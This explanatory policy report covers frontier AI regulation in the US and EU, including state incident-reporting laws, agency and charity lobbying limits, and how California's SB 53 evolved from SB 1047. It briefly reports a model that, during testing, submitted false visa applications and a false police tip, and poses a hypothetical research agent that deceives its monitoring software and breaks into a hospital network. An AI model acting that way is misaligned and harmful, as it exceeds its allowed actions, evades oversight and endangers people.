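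The government can also apply pressure as a customer. A commentary in Lawfare argues that it could require developers to join the voluntary framework if they want its business, without any formal licensing rule. A developer that doesn't want federal contracts could presumably still decline, although export controls would remain a threat.

Outsiders can't easily determine how compulsory the framework is because they haven't seen it. The White House finalised it in August but still hadn't released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it, as Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Drafting groups can't propose line-by-line amendments to a secret framework as they can to a published bill.

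### Who enforces the state laws and the EU's AI Act

Four laws now give public bodies explicit duties over frontier AI. In each of the three American states, one office receives reports and the attorney general brings the main lawsuits.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Who can penalise | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, by suing | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
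| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, by suing; the department, for missing or false disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| Illinois, 2026 law | State emergency management agency | Attorney general, by suing | In the same $1–3 million range | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | European Commission, which acts through the AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since August 2026 |

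California's Office of Emergency Services normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Under SB 53, it also runs the channel for reporting AI incidents, receives developers' summaries every three months of the risks from using their models internally, and sends the Legislature and governor an anonymised annual report. It can pass individual reports to other parts of government after strongly considering risks such as exposing trade secrets, but it doesn't impose the law's fines.

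The attorney general enforces the law and can sue a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, or violating its own safety framework. Gluck shows that every frontier developer must report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and failed to report a disaster would therefore not face that penalty.

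New York's office has more powers. It can make rules, and it can charge large developers for the cost of running the disclosure programme, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget for that. It also learns about incidents sooner. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident from when they reasonably believe it has happened, while California gives them 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. For a developer with billions in revenue, an injunction might hurt more than a $3 million penalty.

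California and New York cap penalties for each violation, not in total as Zweifel-Keegan describes, so a company that broke several duties could pay more than the cap. The sums are still small for the largest developers. Illinois relies less on fines and more on its annual audits.

The EU AI Office comes closest to a full regulator of frontier AI. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gets its powers from the EU's AI Act, which covers providers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the providers are based. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, the Commission can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider for refusing access or giving false information. The maximum fine is 3%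 of the provider's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million.

Nobody can judge these regulators by their record yet. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, New York's law hasn't taken effect, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. California's law has been in force longest, but a developer that secretly missed a reporting deadline might leave no public trace for months. Once there are a few annual reports, they should at least show how many incidents developers have reported.

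### The same incident, body by body

In October 2026 the US government had to respond after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August. Another false submission was a homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The State Department hadn't processed any of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded by declaring that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". A regulator's order would normally cite a statute and a penalty for noncompliance, but their declaration cited neither.

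The state laws might not have applied. Their definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows materially greater risk. A false visa application is alarming, but it doesn't obviously fit any of these.

A worse case would involve more of these bodies. Suppose a large developer sells a frontier model in America and Europe and also runs it internally as a research agent. One Monday, its engineers discover that the agent has tricked the company's monitoring software, broken into a hospital's network and shut down a ward's equipment, injuring two patients. Assume all the state laws are fully in force.

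If patients are still in danger, the company has until Tuesday to tell an appropriate authority. By Thursday it must report to the New York office, which can pass the report to the state attorney general. The company must also inform the EU AI Office without undue delay. The Commission could then demand the company's records, test the model and, if the danger were serious enough, order the company to restrict it in Europe. None of the American state offices could do that on its own authority.

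California's Office of Emergency Services may have to wait two weeks for its report if the immediate danger has passed. The attorney general's options then depend more on the company's conduct than on the patients' injuries. If the developer published everything required, followed its framework and reported on time, the attorney general has no violation to sue over under SB 53, though the patients could still sue under ordinary injury law. If the developer had promised in its framework to isolate research agents from the internet and hadn't done so, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. In Illinois, an auditor could check at the next annual audit whether the company had kept the same promise.

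CAISI could offer to test the model under its agreement with the company, and Britain's AI Security Institute could do the same. They might well understand the failure better than any of the enforcers, but they would need the company's cooperation, which federal prosecutors would not. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise computer-crime cases against people who use AI to break into systems, but prosecutors would struggle to show criminal intent if no employee had wanted the model to break in.

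Congress or a state legislature could summon the company's executives and then change the law, which would normally affect only later incidents.

A drafting group would have less power over the company than any of these bodies. It could submit its own report through California's public channel, but it couldn't sue the company under the RAISE Act, which gives private parties no right to do so. It could compare the company's public account with the company's published framework, report any discrepancy to the attorney general, and brief reporters. Before the company's report to the state was due, the group could also draft an amendment to cut California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but a legislator would have to introduce it.

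## What limits do official offices and drafting groups work under?

In November 2026, California officials recommended making developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, nearly the same amendment the imaginary group might have drafted. Like the group, the officials needed a legislator to introduce it, but they had taken up the subject on the governor's orders. The law limits what official bodies may propose and to whom. Drafting groups can propose anything, but tax and lobbying laws affect how much they can spend on it and what they must disclose.

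### What US agencies may ask Congress for

Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges have interpreted unclear parts of federal agencies' enabling statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. If an AI bill merely tells a regulator to "oversee" frontier developers, a court may well decide that the regulator can't set testing standards. Drafters who want it to have that power should write it into the bill.

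If scientists at the federal testing center, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), conclude that Congress should make testing compulsory, they can't send it a bill directly. Circular A-19, a 1979 instruction from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires their department to submit the proposal to OMB first. OMB asks other agencies for their views and checks the proposal against the president's program. If the two conflict, the department may not send the proposal to Congress. OMB also clears agencies' testimony and their written views on other people's bills. President Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, so OMB would probably block a proposal for compulsory testing.

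The center's views on legislation therefore needed clearance from the White House even before officials asked its staff to report informally to an office there. By law, a few financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, can send Congress their recommendations without clearance, but the center can't.

The circular does let an agency draft a bill without clearing the text when a committee or member of Congress asks for one, as long as the agency tells OMB and states that the draft doesn't commit the agency or the administration to a position. Federal officials can therefore write bills for legislators much as a drafting group does, but only on request, and they can't then campaign for the result.

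Federal law also bars officials from using appropriated money to influence federal or state legislation unless Congress has expressly allowed it (18 U.S.C. 1913). Officials may still answer legislators' requests and make recommendations through proper channels. The Justice Department has read the ban narrowly, as aimed at large campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators. Congress adds similar bans, known as riders, to its annual spending laws.

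An agency can easily break a rider. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, decided that the Environmental Protection Agency had engaged in illegal grassroots lobbying. A post on the agency's blog about a clean-water rule had linked to the websites of two environmental groups, where readers could find appeals to contact Congress. The agency disagreed with the decision. For the environmental groups, publishing those appeals was normal.

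Even when an agency clearly has the power to make a rule, it has to act slowly and in public. It normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, answers the significant ones, and publishes the final rule with its reasons at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A company that dislikes the rule can then ask a court to strike it down. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy didn't have to consult anyone when it rewrote its model bill between 2024 and 2025 to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

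Two other procedural laws can slow an agency's research for a proposal but don't apply to non-governmental drafting groups. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies generally needs OMB's approval, even if answering is voluntary, and must first invite public comment on the questions. If it sets up a panel of outside experts to advise it collectively, it usually has to publish a charter, balance the panel's membership and open its meetings to the public.

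Federal law protects agency employees' right to petition Congress and give it information, and they can express opinions on their own time. But an agency scientist who does this speaks only as a citizen, and risks prosecution for revealing a developer's trade secrets.

### Drafting offices and civil servants

The lawyers who put bills into legal form follow stricter neutrality rules. The House of Representatives' Office of the Legislative Counsel must stay impartial on policy and keep its communications with members confidential, as a private lawyer would. California's Legislative Counsel has similar duties, and its staff may not urge or oppose legislation. If a legislator brings them a weak bill on frontier AI, they can point out that a definition is unclear or a clause may be unconstitutional, but they can't lobby for a stronger bill.

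This confidentiality is one reason outsiders struggle to find out who wrote a bill. Counsel may have an email showing that a group supplied every word, but only the legislator can release it. Counsel also works for legislators rather than groups, so a group that wants professional drafting before it has found a legislator to author the bill must pay for it or find a volunteer. ControlAI, for example, got help from Daniel Greenberg.

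Officials have a similar duty when outsiders propose a law directly to voters. In February 2026, California's attorney general had to summarise one such proposal. The summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (Attorney General of California, 2026), describes a new regulator called the AI Safety Commission, with seven appointed members. Companies would have to submit safety plans to the commission and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities. State law requires such summaries to be impartial, so this one isn't evidence that the attorney general supported the proposal or helped write it.

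British civil servants are impartial in a different sense. They serve the government, whichever party is in power, and the Civil Service Code requires them to carry out ministers' decisions with equal commitment whether or not they agree. They give evidence to parliamentary committees on behalf of ministers. The lawyers of the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, who draft the government's bills, are also civil servants.

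The staff of Britain's AI Security Institute work under these rules. They can publish test results and privately brief ministers on how dangerous a model is, but they can't publicly campaign for ControlAI's bill while the government opposes a ban. If ministers decided to support a ban, the same civil servants would have to help draft it.

### California's November 2026 report

Officials can have much more influence when a politician asks them what the law should be. On 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The agency had to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts, and address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of at least four ideas.

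The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went well beyond the four ideas in the order.

| Subject in the governor's order | Recommendation in the report |
|---|---|
| Placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs | Make embedded evaluators mandatory, and license the organisations that supply them |
| Independent checks of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments | Require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state |
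| A "kill switch" for frontier models | Make developers demonstrate that they can shut models down, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency |
| A wider definition of critical safety incidents | Expand reporting and shorten the deadline to 48 hours |
| Not among the four | Allow the state to cap the use of AI to design its own successors; make developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development; protect contractors and former employees who report dangers |

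The most radical of these is the cap on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes a power to cap the practice, which a future regulator might use strictly, loosely or not at all. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he hadn't expected to find a ban on it on page six, according to the Governor's collection of reactions, *What they are saying* (2026), though "ban" is slightly too strong.

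Accounts of who wrote the report differ. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, credits a panel of four experts. The Governor of California's summary credits the agency and says the agency consulted the panel and the emergency office. The Governor's summary is probably more accurate because the order made the agency responsible, but the panel may still have supplied many of the ideas.

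The four experts weren't state officials. Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich are professors, and Jason Goldman is on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity. Nelson, Reich and Goldman had also held federal posts. Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of independent verification organisations and congratulated Hadfield by name. Outsiders' ideas can thus become law through an official report, just as they can through a model bill. The report has the governor's backing, and readers can at least see who the advisers were.

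The agency did not make some decisions that a complete bill would have to make. Bullock was encouraged that it explicitly left the legislature to decide who pays the verification organisations and who selects them. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the agency did suggest considering having state officials assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire them. According to the same story, Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

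Bullock also thought that much of the incident-reporting proposal's value would depend on the statutory wording. For example, a 48-hour deadline could start when an incident happens, when an engineer first notices something odd, or when the company concludes that the incident was serious. In the last case, a company could delay its report by delaying its conclusion. Drafting groups specialise in such details, and they can now cite an official report when they work on them.

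Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had already drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He didn't name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. It isn't clear whether any outside group supplied text for the four bills.

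Newsom also said he planned to issue another executive order the following week to let agencies start administrative work before the bills pass. The agencies could then plan, recruit and prepare forms, but they couldn't make a developer accept an embedded evaluator until the legislature acted. Similarly, the September order sped up work on two laws Newsom had already signed, with deadlines in May and December 2027, but he could use it only to request advice about new duties.

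Most Californian bills don't take effect until the January after they pass. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Felix Moses, 2026) lists the faster routes: an urgency vote, the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. Newsom would prefer a special session. Under the state constitution, a law passed in a special session normally takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, and an immediate start would still require an urgency vote. Wolffe's report that the new laws would take effect immediately is therefore a little optimistic.

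California also has standing requests for official advice. Under the State of California's *Government Code section 11549.65*, lawyers for every state agency must consider how generative AI affects the matters their agency regulates and recommend any necessary updates. The Government Operations Agency must also give the legislature a plan for CalCompute, a public computing project, by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. These requests are narrower than the governor's. For example, a lawyer at the insurance department can recommend changes to insurance rules, but section 11549.65 doesn't cover proposals to redesign frontier model regulation.

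### How US tax law limits lobbying

US tax law allows a non-profit to write a bill, but it affects how much the group can spend promoting the bill and who will fund the group. Most research groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, a charity can't support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying can't be a "substantial" part of what it does.

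The law doesn't define "substantial", so a cautious charity may lobby far less than it legally could. Since 1976, most charities have been able to choose a numerical limit instead, under section 501(h), by filing a short form. The limit is a share of the charity's yearly spending on its charitable purposes, and the share falls as spending rises. A charity that spends $3 million a year would calculate its limit as follows.

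| Part of yearly spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total: $3,000,000 | | $300,000 |

A table from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, gives the same answer with a shorter calculation. For a charity of this size, the limit is $225,000 plus 5 percent of spending above $1.5 million.

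The charity can spend up to $75,000 of its $300,000 limit on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a particular bill. It can spend the whole $300,000 on direct lobbying, such as meeting legislators to promote the bill. If it spends $340,000 on direct lobbying, it owes $10,000, a 25 percent tax on the extra $40,000. It loses its tax exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years averages more than $450,000 a year, one and a half times the limit.

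The formula lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. One that spends $500,000 can use 20 percent of it for lobbying, while the $3 million charity can use 10 percent. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when its total spending is $17 million. A research institute with a $50 million budget could therefore use only 2 percent of it to lobby.

If a charity writes a model bill and asks a legislator to introduce it, the cost of that request counts toward the charity's lobbying limit, even though the bill doesn't have a number yet. The cost usually includes the staff time spent preparing the request. Volunteers' unpaid time doesn't count. A balanced study of a bill doesn't count as lobbying either, even if it reaches a conclusion, as long as it gives readers enough facts to form their own opinion and doesn't directly urge them to act.

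Technical advice is also exempt if a legislative committee or other governmental body requests it in writing. A request from a single legislator isn't enough. A charity could draft clauses for a committee that asked for them without using any of its $300,000. Comments on a regulator's proposed rule don't count as lobbying either, so a charity can spend far more on shaping a rule than on shaping the statute behind it.

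Groups that want to lobby without these limits can organise under section 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Policy did. Such a group can spend all its money on lobbying for its cause and can do some election work, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. For a donor in the 32 percent federal tax bracket, a $100,000 gift costs about $68,000 after tax if it goes to a charity and the full amount if it goes to a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) that lobbies also can't receive federal grants.

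Funders have further reasons to prefer charities. A private foundation pays a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, but it can give a charity general support, part of which the charity may then spend on lobbying. Many wealthy donors also give through donor-advised funds, which usually pay out only to charities.

Some organisations therefore run a charity for research and a separate 501(c)(4) for lobbying, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. The two must keep separate accounts, and the charity can't use the 501(c)(4) to get around its own lobbying limit. The Center for AI Policy started with only a 501(c)(4). It estimated in 2025 that a charity could have done about 40 percent of its work, and it was waiting for the IRS to approve a companion charity when it ran short of money.

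### Registering to lobby

Federal lobbying law requires disclosure but doesn't cap spending. An organisation must register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbyist is roughly someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. A group with three employees in Washington could easily meet both conditions for registration. A registered organisation files quarterly reports on its lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, the institutions they contacted and roughly how much it spent.

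Lobbying reports can show that a group lobbied on a bill, but not whether it wrote the bill. The group doesn't have to attach its drafts or name the staff members who received them. An early draft would be more useful than these reports for tracing where a clause came from.

California has its own lobbying register, and groups that employ lobbyists there report their payments every quarter. A lobbyist can't give an official gifts worth more than $10 a month. The gift limit might barely affect a small AI safety group, but the group has to keep the same kinds of records as an oil company.

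### British charity and campaign law

British law restricts a charity's purpose more tightly than American law does. In England and Wales, a charity can campaign to change the law if this supports its charitable purpose, but changing the law can't be the purpose itself. A charity that exists to educate people about technology could back a clause on AI testing as part of that work, but a group that exists only to get superintelligence banned would have trouble registering as a charity.

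ControlAI is a not-for-profit company, a form that lets a group pursue a purely political aim. A company without charitable status can't claim Gift Aid, which adds 25p of government money to every pound a taxpayer gives to a charity. But it can concentrate on one bill without having to show the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales, that its campaign serves a wider charitable purpose.

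The British lobbying register is much narrower than the American one. It covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, but not a group's own employees or meetings with ordinary MPs. ControlAI's staff therefore didn't have to register for the more than 160 meetings they held with politicians. A similar effort in Washington would probably have required registration and quarterly reports.

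Campaigners face stricter rules near an election. In the year before a general election, a group must notify the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 across the UK on certain public campaigning. The rule covers activity that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence how they vote. An advertisement asking people to vote only for candidates who support a superintelligence ban would probably qualify, but briefing an MP on the wording of clause 3 would not.

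### Are drafting groups freer than officials?

Drafting groups are freer than agency staff to advocate. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project praised California's report the day after its release, and Freedman promised that Fathom would be "pushing" the states and the federal government to act on it. A federal agency that spent public money urging people to contact their representatives about a bill would probably break the spending riders.

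Non-governmental groups are freer to advocate than government scientists, drafters and career civil servants, but they have much less of an advantage over elected politicians and senior appointees. Newsom promoted the report in Washington, and his office published a page of praise from advocates, company staff and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra. The federal riders don't bind a state governor. At the federal level, the Justice Department has interpreted the ban on lobbying with public money as leaving the president and senior appointees largely free to argue for legislation in public.

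Officials often know more than the groups do. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests, but staff at the Office of Emergency Services can read them. An official who has read the reports could recommend a better definition of an incident than a group working from newspaper stories, but might not be able to say publicly which case prompted it. Federal officials have had the same advantage with the White House's secret framework for testing models.

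A drafting group also needs enough staff to use its freedom. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California. They may now have to follow at least four bills at once, each with its own amendments and hearings. Officials have competing duties too, but the governor can order an agency to put this work first, as he did in September.

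Congress or a state legislature can cut an agency's budget, but agencies usually get more warning of a funding loss than non-governmental groups do. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy announced that it would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days. California's Government Operations Agency has work on AI auditing scheduled until at least December 2027, and its staff don't have to find donors to pay for it.

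## How did California's frontier AI law get from outside groups to the statute book?

SB 53 is the best-documented case of outside groups bringing an AI safety bill to a legislature, because California publishes each version of a bill, the committees' analyses and the sponsors' names. The bill grew out of a stricter one, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed exactly a year before he signed SB 53.

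### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its organisational sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against hackers and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised these duties in its analysis of SB 53, which compared the two bills.

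Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have helped set auditing standards and could have issued regulations changing which models the law covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train such a model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

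Under the vetoed bill, developers would have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

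Wiener narrowed the bill in August 2024, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and kept only the board. He also removed perjury charges for false safety certifications. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that the federal government should regulate these risks.

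The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, but the Chamber of Commerce and other organisations urged Newsom to veto it, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. He vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's standards also did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, so strict standards would apply to even the most basic uses of a large model. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

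Newsom was still open to a state law. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He didn't specifically criticize the audits, the shutdown requirement or the attorney general's powers.

Newsom and industry groups both argued against SB 1047 that small companies can build risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they had made this argument when they wrote about SB 53 a year later. Newsom may not have taken the point from them, since several academics were also making it.

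After the veto, Economic Security California Action's director, Teri Olle, said in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI development. The bill's three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised in a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation.

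### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft, took public comments in March 2025, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June.

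The working group did not endorse a particular bill. Its principle was "trust but verify", which meant making developers disclose more and giving outsiders ways to check those disclosures. It cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, as an example of what can happen when only companies know their products' risks.

Several of the recommendations were specific enough to turn into law. The group proposed requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy, even if the conduct breaks no law. It also supported independent evaluation and wanted legislators to be able to change the legal thresholds as the technology changed.

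The working group disagreed with what became SB 53 on one point. It called thresholds based on developer size "generally undesirable", because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, while a large company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI.

### A narrow bill grows

SB 53 got its number on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), but Wiener didn't announce its contents until February, so it probably began as a placeholder. Tech Policy Press's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes him saying at the time that he was "closely monitoring" the working group.

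The early bill contained only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored this bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In a letter to a Senate committee in March, the three groups argued that AI researchers would probably be the first to notice a danger to the public, but that their contracts often barred them from reporting it. The committee had received no letters of opposition. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, when it did not yet contain a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

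Wiener added those duties in the Assembly after the working group published its final report. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* cites his office as saying that the report had heavily influenced the amendments. It also quotes Encode's Nathan Calvin, who said that his organisation and others had been talking about these concerns "for a while". Both accounts are plausible, because safety plans had been in SB 1047 before the working group existed, and the report gave Wiener a reason to bring them back that the governor could hardly dismiss.

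In July the Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill to make it stricter. Wiener agreed to the amendments, according to the California Legislature's record. From 2030, developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. The committee's staff compared relying on companies' self-assessments to letting students grade their own exams, but allowed four years for the young auditing industry to grow. The amendments also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

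The same amendments limited the bill to developers with annual revenues above $100 million, to avoid burdening start-ups. The staff listed this among the changes that incorporated the working group's recommendations, even though the working group had cautioned against this kind of threshold.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
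| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with set safeguards | Published "in specific detail" | Published, describing the developer's approach |
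| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific duty |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must explain its decision | Allowed, with a published summary of its risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Risks from internal use | Ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Assessments published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
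| Updating the definitions | Board of Frontier Models, by regulation | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends; Legislature decides |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million per violation |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required | Not required |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Planned, if the state funds it |

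The biggest change between the two bills came before any of SB 53's amendments. SB 1047 would have required developers to meet a legal standard of safety and let the state punish those that didn't. Even the July version of SB 53 only required them to describe their own standards and follow them.

### The September amendments

Wiener cut the bill back in early September, a little over a week before the session ended. The 2 September version required no audits and had a revenue threshold of $500 million. It strengthened the bill in one way, by explicitly requiring developers to comply with their safety plans as well as publish them. The 5 September version changed much more.

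The privacy committee's analysis lists the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". This is accurate, but the analysis omits that the penalties in July depended on whether the developer knew it was breaking the law and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophe.

| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in the final law |
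|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine fell only for the worst repeat offenders. For a company that innocently published a report late, it rose a hundredfold to $1 million, and the company lost its 30 days to correct the mistake. The final law bases the fine on the severity of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for lateness. Still, the trade associations had grounds for complaining that the new version allowed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

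The whistleblower protections shrank more clearly. The July text covered contractors, freelancers, board members and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The final law's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude an outside tester hired to look for dangerous behaviour and an engineer in another department who sees something alarming, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect the engineer.

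The July text would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Developers now send the state only summaries, which the public can't obtain through a records request. The public and drafting groups probably lost more information from this change than from any other in the bill, because a company's most capable models are often ones it hasn't released.

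The September text also added the ban on local rules, which reaches back to cover any adopted since 1 January 2025.

Some less noticeable changes mattered as much. The July text counted any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a critical safety incident, but the final law counts it only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have had to report it under the July text but not under that part of the final law. The final law also dropped a model's first crossing of one of the developer's own danger thresholds from the list of reportable incidents.

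The September amendments also deleted the words "in specific detail" from the requirement that companies describe their safety plans. The trade associations thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail required. The deletion helps explain why California now has little power to object when a company such as xAI publishes a cursory plan.

CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. Wiener confirmed this in general terms after the signing, in a statement reproduced on Longterm Wiki that thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Neither specified which amendments the governor's office had wanted. Both had reasons to be generous to a governor whose signature they needed or had just received, but it would be odd for them to invent his involvement.

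### Companies and trade associations

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. It preferred federal rules, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. Without a law, it argued, competition might push companies to weaken their safety programmes. The bill therefore required little new work from Anthropic and held its rivals to the same practices. Anthropic gave up little by supporting it, though its support may still have been sincere.

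OpenAI is on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents. In August 2025 it had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had made safety agreements with a federal agency or signed the EU's code of practice. SB 53 has a narrower provision that lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

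Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports.

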